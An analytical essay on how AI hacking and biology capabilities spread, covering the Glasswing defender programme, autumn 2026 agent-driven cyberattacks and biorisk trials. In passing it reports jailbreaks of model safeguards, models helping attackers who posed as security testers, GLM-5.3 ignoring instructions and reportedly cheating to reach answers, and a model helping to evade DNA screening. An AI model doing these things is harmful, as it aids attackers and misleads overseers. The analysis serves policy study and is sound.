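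But imitators can learn only from the answers a closed model gives them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If American models refuse to write exploits for the public, their answers contain few examples to copy.

### Anthropic's forecast

In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that other developers would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. A month earlier, its CEO, Dario Amodei, had said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

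The forecast overestimated how long the ability to build exploits would take to spread. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's own tests on the Chrome flaws, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months after the forecast. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". OpenAI arguably had one before Anthropic made the forecast. GPT-5.5 came out in April and completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, compared with six for Mythos Preview.

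The forecast holds up better if a model in the same class has to match Mythos Preview at every kind of hacking. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the news site AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 was still behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

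The forecast may have missed partly because Z.ai didn't have to train a new model from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier, and in July it couldn't build a single full exploit in the joint government test. This is close to Toner's fear of a technique that suddenly makes existing models better at hacking.

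Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight progress left little point in debating who should have Mythos Preview. The July tests suggest he was early, because defenders with Mythos Preview could still do things that nobody could do with a downloaded model. Much of that advantage had gone two months later.

Z.ai delayed the spread by two weeks when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for extra safety testing. That delay is about a tenth of the time since Mythos Preview's announcement. Two weeks is long enough for a browser maker to ship a few urgent fixes, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment. The extra testing also didn't produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

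### From having a model to using it well

An attacker needs hardware that can run one of these models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end gaming card has a few dozen. Most people would have to rent servers, which costs money and can leave records that police could trace.

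In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of the best AI systems. An attacker must therefore wait several months to run a new capability on rented machines and up to a year to run it at home. The finding concerned general ability, so it may not apply to long attacks, which require far more computation than answering a question.

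The attacker also has to break into the network, whereas AISI's simulated attacks start from inside it. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. If that rate held against real networks without defenders, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If a company monitors its network, the first failed attempt might get the attacker thrown out.

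Attackers also still need some skill, although the models reduce how much. Kumari describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit. It took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. But Anthropic's researchers ran that test, and they knew which flaws to give the model and how to tell whether the exploit worked. A novice might spend the same amount and get nothing usable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests, which would inconvenience criminals as well as honest users.

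Some attackers used existing models instead of waiting for better ones. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

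## What defenders did with a head start in cybersecurity

The spring and summer of 2026 were the first large test of Toner's adaptation buffer. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of selling it to the public. Attackers could download GLM-5.3 four to five months later. Defenders' actions in between are the best evidence so far on whether people use such a buffer and whether using it makes them safer.

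### Who got the model early

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, began with about 50 organisations. They included launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In May, Anthropic said it was keeping the model from everyone else because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

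The argument for giving defenders a head start was that AI could find old flaws that people had missed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers using older methods had probably missed such flaws too, but they could find them with a similar model, so defenders needed to fix as many as they could before attackers had one.

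Some of the first results were encouraging. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. It had found 22 in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, some of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Organisations in these sectors often take longest to repair their systems, but the new members had less than three months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Also in June, a US government order suspended access to two of Anthropic's newer models for almost three weeks. In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3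 became public, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three access levels, which any qualifying security team can apply to join.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

By 22 May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in software they maintained. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them.

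The next table follows the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw | 6,202 |
| A security firm or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| The check confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

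The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings straight to them. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530. The share was low partly because most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that Anthropic usually gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce.

But Anthropic acknowledged that the low number also reflected a real problem. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers then have to design a repair that doesn't break anything else, which took them two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many were already struggling with large numbers of poor bug reports other people had produced with AI. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

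Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells for scanning and fixing code, used a weaker, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. These weren't necessarily as serious as the 530, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic plausibly attributes the faster repairs to the fact that a company can tell its own engineers to fix its code, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to wait for volunteers.

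The model had therefore shortened only the first part of the defenders' work, finding flaws. If a project needs a month to find a flaw and six months to check it, fix it and distribute the repair, finding the flaw in a day cuts the total from seven months to just over six. The project may even become slower if its maintainers spend their time reading reports.

### What changed at the large companies

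*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that couldn't get it. The first group is 13 organisations: the twelve launch partners (Anthropic counts itself as one) and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which couldn't join later because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025.

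Mosk counts the software flaws each firm published in the six months before and after the launch. Mosk assumes that, without Glasswing, both groups' numbers would have grown at the same rate. If so, any extra growth in the Glasswing group is the effect of having the model. As a check, Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't just clearing a backlog of old reports. The average firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch and 32 a month after it.

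A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%. That comparison stops at the end of May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June, so it misses the months with the largest increases. The Chinese firms are much smaller than the Glasswing firms, and Chinese law restricts what they can tell foreign organisations about flaws. Both differences could affect the comparison, although Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices had changed around the launch. The 120% figure is better read as the upper end of a range than as a precise estimate.

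Repairs kept up with the larger number of disclosures. Mosk looked at flaws that outside researchers had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a company about a flaw and when the company ships a fix. Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Groups that distribute versions of Linux also passed on fixes as quickly as before, with a median of one day. But these figures leave out flaws that companies had found and not yet fixed. The 13 organisations published about 470 extra flaws a month between them, whereas the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month.

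The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, however, so the lower share doesn't show that attacks fell.

The firms together published about 380 flaws a month before the launch, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0% even though attacks have not fallen. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as suggestive, not established. With so few exploited flaws, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

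Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws in the first three months. This addresses one worry about Glasswing, that publishing so many flaws would give attackers a list of targets. It is still unknown whether the firms also found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. If they did, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers are already using when the company publishes them) should eventually fall. It hadn't fallen yet, but Mosk wouldn't expect it to, because attackers had prepared most of that period's zero-days before the launch.

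Firms outside the programme may also have gained. Many companies pay independent researchers who find flaws in their products. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They seem to have moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos Preview. Mosk cautions that part of the 57% drop may reflect a decline that began before the launch.

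### Why the open-source count looks so much worse

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck says the programme's results look like a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge a rival source, but its main figures come from Anthropic's own public ledger. On 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

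VulnCheck and Mosk can both be right because Mosk studied mostly large companies with paid security teams, while VulnCheck counted findings in projects that often depend on volunteers. They also counted flaws at different stages. Companies usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so unfixed flaws barely appear in Mosk's data but make up nearly all of VulnCheck's total.

Much of the confusion about Glasswing comes from comparing totals that measure different things:

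- The 10,000 flaws from May are serious ones that partners found, mostly in their own software.
- The 37,966 findings are Anthropic's own, in open-source projects. They are of every severity, and many may turn out to be harmless. The equivalent total in May was 23,019.
- The 75 fixes from May include only serious open-source flaws, while the 217 from November include minor ones.
- VulnCheck also counts 442 flaws that have an entry in the international register of software flaws and that it could trace to Anthropic.

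The last total suggests that 217 is too low. Companies and projects usually publish a register entry along with a fix, so maintainers have probably fixed most of the 442. Anthropic updates its ledger only occasionally, in large batches. The ledger also marks about 1,670 findings as duplicates, and other people may already have fixed some of those.

The repair rate of 0.6% (217 of 37,966) is a poor measure of maintainers' performance, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public by November. But even if maintainers had fixed all 442 flaws in VulnCheck's count, that would be only about 1% of the model's findings.

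VulnCheck also questions the quality of the findings. In October, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports about their code. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that the other six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, and a well-tested one, so it may not be typical. In May, security firms had confirmed about 90% of the serious findings they checked. But reading 25 reports to find six minor flaws leaves maintainers less time for serious ones.

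Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if the programme had succeeded, because maintainers would have fixed flaws before attackers found them. Mosk's results are similarly ambiguous, and Mosk relied partly on VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

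### The patch gap

The more fixes developers publish, the more often attackers can take advantage of the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's Firefox experiment in more detail. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No AI provider blocked or refused the work.

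The price of about $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including failed attempts and a realistic test environment. Someone starting from nothing would therefore pay far more for a first attack, though later ones would be cheap. About $100,000 spent on Google Chrome produced no successful attack. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the most recent attacks depended on, which should make new ones harder.

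Ament and colleagues want software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a fix becomes public a week before users get it and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it reveals, users are exposed for five days.

Google's threat researchers say that some real attackers now use AI agents to study fixes and automatically attack servers that don't have them yet, as quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). The result from Ament and colleagues shows that a company can find and fix a flaw before attackers know about it and still leave its users worse off for a few days. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

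### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks then rose sharply in the autumn, but most of the attacks agencies described had little to do with the flaws Glasswing set out to fix. Attackers used free programs such as ARTEX and Cairn, which direct teams of AI agents to probe a target and break in. Security professionals had developed such tools to test systems with the owner's permission. The programs connect to whatever AI model the user chooses.

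UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had recorded several such incidents since September, some of which disrupted the victims' operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the weaknesses the tools exploited, including default passwords, leaked login details and badly configured systems. The NCSC said in advice published on 24 November that the tools weren't relying on software flaws, new or known. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

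Companies in Japan have to report leaks of personal data to a national regulator. According to Nippon.com's article *Double Trouble*, the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, at least eight times as many per day. Data on about 260 million people leaked in roughly half a year. That is more than twice Japan's population, so many people's details leaked more than once.

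The Japanese figures are weak evidence about AI in particular. *Nhật Bản báo động làn sóng rò rỉ dữ liệu*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says only that people think AI tools helped with many of the breaches. An attack on one cloud provider can also expose many of its customers, each of which may file a report, so the 830 reports may represent fewer than 830 attacks. Experts quoted in the article blamed most of the breaches on known flaws, wrong settings and weak access controls, which is close to what the NCSC found in Britain.

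The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies, and had sometimes gained privileged access to a network within three hours of targeting it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that in one set of attacks, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers broke into a backup service and then tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations connected to it, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

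The FBI then issued a broader warning on 5 December that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes recent breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. American officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China, though US agencies haven't confirmed this and China denies it.

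The FBI found that the attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, because these were cheap, capable enough and helped anyone who described an attack as a security test. Trying default passwords on thousands of systems does not require the best open-weight model, so the autumn attacks would probably have happened even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3.

AI increased the number of organisations that attackers could examine closely. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. An AI agent can, with little effort, search a small company's forgotten web pages and old code for a way in, so being obscure no longer protects anyone. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks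 Against Federal Agencies*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly said that AI tools let attackers attack more organisations, faster and in more ways, but don't change which weaknesses they target.

Some Japanese data fit Roth's argument. Nippon.com's *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* reports that in the first nine months of 2026, leaks from cyberattacks nearly doubled at firms with 300 or fewer employees and rose 33% at firms with more than 1,000. But medium-sized firms had the smallest rise, at 25%, and the figures stop before the October surge.

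Defenders can't automate as freely as attackers can, which Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls an inconvenient truth in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something in the victim's network, but a company that lets an agent shut down suspicious systems may halt its own business. Roth gives the example of an alert that arrives within seconds, while managers may still need an hour to decide whether to take a system offline.

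The NCSC is probably right that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it saw. It may be too optimistic about attacks in general, because the current tools are fast but easy to detect, and the agency is less likely to hear about a careful intruder. Criminals also exploit new flaws when they can, as they did within days of learning about the serious PHP flaws in October.

A larger problem is that many organisations still don't follow good practice they have known about for years. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC's annual review, covering the year to August 2026, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. According to the review's summary, quoted in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, AI "did not create these cyber security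 weaknesses; it revealed them".

### Whether the buffer worked

The head start worked best for large software companies. They found far more flaws and fixed the ones they disclosed as quickly as before, mostly while attackers had nothing as good as Mythos Preview. Some governments got results too. Two British pilot programmes that used AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

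How many attacks this prevented depends on how often attackers would have found the same flaws. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger gives a rough indication. The count rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding those flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If honest researchers can independently find the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so can criminals, and each early fix removes an opportunity for them. However, the increase may partly reflect a delayed update to the ledger, and even the higher number is only 4.4% of the findings.

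For open-source projects, the buffer was too short for the amount of work it created, but a longer one might not have helped much. At the rate the ledger recorded in September and October, another four months would have added about 30 fixes. The real number would be higher because the ledger misses some fixes, but a project with two volunteers mainly needs more people. Anthropic seems to have concluded the same, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

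The autumn attacks show a different limit to what a head start can do, because many of the victims hadn't started fixing weaknesses that they had been able to fix for years with methods experts already understood. Glasswing was never going to change a small company's default password, so these attacks weren't a failure of Glasswing. Delaying Mythos-class models for longer wouldn't have protected the victims either, since the attackers used cheaper models that were already public.

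This is awkward for the misuse-timing view, which treats the time before a capability spreads as the main thing defenders lack. Someone who wants lasting restrictions could argue that a temporary delay is useless if organisations don't use it, so governments should try to stop the spread altogether. But restrictions on the best models wouldn't have covered the ones that attackers used, and nobody can withdraw those now. The autumn attacks give more support to Toner's advice to get simple defensive tools to the people who run water plants and hospitals. The neglect of basic precautions suggests these people also need money and a legal duty to use the tools, which Toner does not rely on.

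Defenders have barely begun to face the harder test of attackers who use AI to find and exploit new flaws on a large scale. Mosk's data on flaws exploited within three months cover only flaws published through June, about two months before GLM-5.3 came out. Attackers may have been slow to use the new ability, or they may not need it while default passwords still work. If they don't need it yet, better basic security would push them towards new flaws, and the repairs that companies made during the buffer would matter more.

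Anthropic's choice of partners also left out Chinese firms, which couldn't use Mythos Preview to secure their software. Mosk found that the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals infect in large numbers and use together as a network. People in many countries own these devices, and criminals can use an infected router to attack anyone. Leaving Chinese firms out can therefore put people outside China at risk, even if someone who worries about which country wins the race may be glad of it.

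## Biological weapons, where defence is slower

A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths in an epidemic are irreversible, and a virus can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, smallpox brought by Europeans killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone. A single successful biological attack could therefore do more harm than any cyberattack so far, which makes biology the severe case for the misuse-timing view.

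A biological attack is harder to prepare for than a cyberattack. A browser maker can send a security fix to millions of users in a day. To protect a population from a new virus, scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and nurses have to give it to people one at a time. Protective equipment and disease monitoring help only if governments have paid for them before the outbreak.

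### Months to spread, years to defend

American rules on buying synthetic DNA show how long even a modest defence can take. An executive order of 5 May 2025 told federal agencies to revise or replace the existing rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives both dates). Building vaccine factories would probably take longer than changing purchasing rules.

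AI capabilities spread much faster than defences against biological weapons can be put in place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. Suppose there are six months of warning before a closed model gains a dangerous biological capability, and open models gain it six months later. If the only defence needed were a rule that takes 29 months, and work on it began at the warning, people would be exposed for 17 months. If they also needed vaccine factories, stocks of equipment and a monitoring network, and these took five years (an invented figure), they would be exposed for 48 months.

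Delaying the capability's spread by another six months would cut the 48-month period to 42 months, and building the defences in half the time would cut it to 18. Whether anyone is in danger during that period depends on how much AI helps an attacker.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the best AI models, with the safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

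Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

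The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Few participants completed the core tasks, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, since participants got a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another cause of failure in the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right materials. Only 12 of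 them finished the task, which made poor lab skills seem like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them, and only 29 used a combination that could have worked.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. People who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Still, the higher rate means that bad advice caused some of the failures, and bad advice is easier to correct than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with the newer models.

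### Answering questions and making plans

AI helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

One of the sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers working out what has gone wrong in an experiment. Novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Novices using AI beat the average expert but scored only about half as high as the latest models alone. They may have fallen short of the models partly because they didn't know what to ask or which answers to believe.

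Writing a plan is a step between answering questions and doing the laboratory work. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure as people with only the internet. The institute had some AI-written procedures tested in a laboratory, so its scoring isn't purely theoretical. But participants in Active Site's trial also had models that did well on such tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to them, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's researchers.

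Developers run their own trials before release, usually on planning because it is quicker and safer to test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Reflection's Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because the sample was small, one result was far from the others, and there was no comparison group working without AI.

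Anthropic tested people with more training in its trial for Claude Mythos Preview, where 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even basic university training in biology may help people get more out of AI, because they ask more precise questions and can check the answers. Trials of complete novices could therefore miss the group that gains most.

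Outside testers have found high scores but no large recent improvement. In April, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests, but results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks. In November, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found mixed changes from earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Scores above the experts' are weak evidence of how much further a novice would get in a laboratory with a model's help.

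### How likely forecasters think an epidemic is

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict Active Site's results before they were known. The median forecast across all 77 was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, five times the real figure. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, at 40%.

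The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The estimates included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results. The median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

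A fivefold improvement in novices' success would thus roughly double the estimated risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

These forecasts allow a rough estimate of the value of delay. The increase from 0.3% to 0.7% is 0.4 percentage points of risk per year. If keeping such a capability from spreading for six more months avoided that increase, it would lower the chance of an outbreak by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. For an outbreak that killed a million people, that would prevent 2,000 expected deaths. Six months could therefore be very valuable, even though it is a small part of a 48-month exposure.

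The inputs are weak, however, because the middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Experience won't soon show which forecasts were right either, because even at a risk of 0.7% a year, the world would have a 93% chance of getting through a decade without such an outbreak.

### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

Open-weight models tend to answer dangerous biology questions more readily than closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it, all of which had both legitimate and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. Stronger refusals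 would help only on Z.ai's own service, since people who run the model themselves can get around them.

The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer filters off, the model rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. Within about a week, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Once an open-weight model is published, its developer can fix such a weakness only in the next model.

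### Whether information is what attackers lack

Sceptics think the evidence about AI's ability to answer questions and make plans matters little because attackers mainly lack other things. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that a biological weapon requires facilities, materials and skills learned only through practice, and that every stage of the work has to succeed. If each of seven stages had a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed less than 1% of the time. AI might improve the odds at some stages, but Olvera expects the others to keep the overall chance extremely low. In the past, teams with decades of experience and institutional support did this work.

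If AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven stages to 90%, an attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%, almost six times as high. The calculation also allows only one attempt per stage. With three attempts at each, even an attacker without AI would succeed 39% of the time. But Active Site's participants could try as often as they liked, and more than nine in ten still had not succeeded after eight weeks. A real attacker would also have to pay for every attempt and avoid being noticed.

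Motive is another obstacle. David Manheim, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the few who do rarely have deep biological expertise. This may explain why attacks have been so rare, but it also explains why people worry about AI. If most people willing to attack lack the skill, a tool that makes them more capable removes the main protection. Dario Amodei argues that there may be many such people and that, given an easy method, one of them would eventually use it.

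Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to relying on attackers' inexperience for protection at all. They and their colleagues have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet. But those tasks were only part of what a weapon would require, so the result doesn't show that the whole route is simple.

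Automation may eventually reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and its demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Turner notes that AutoDNA doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work, but it does suggest that attackers' inexperience will protect people less over time.

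The sceptics are probably right about novices using 2025 models. Their case is weaker for people with some training, and for models that no longer produce the bad advice that held back Active Site's participants.

### Controls outside the model

If attackers need materials as well as information, governments can control the materials, whichever AI model the attacker uses. The most developed control is DNA synthesis screening, in which a company that makes DNA to order compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Gammack, the head of one such company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible firms already screen, but that screening costs money and a competitor that skips it may win the order.

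The new American policy makes screening compulsory for part of the market. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. These suppliers must screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

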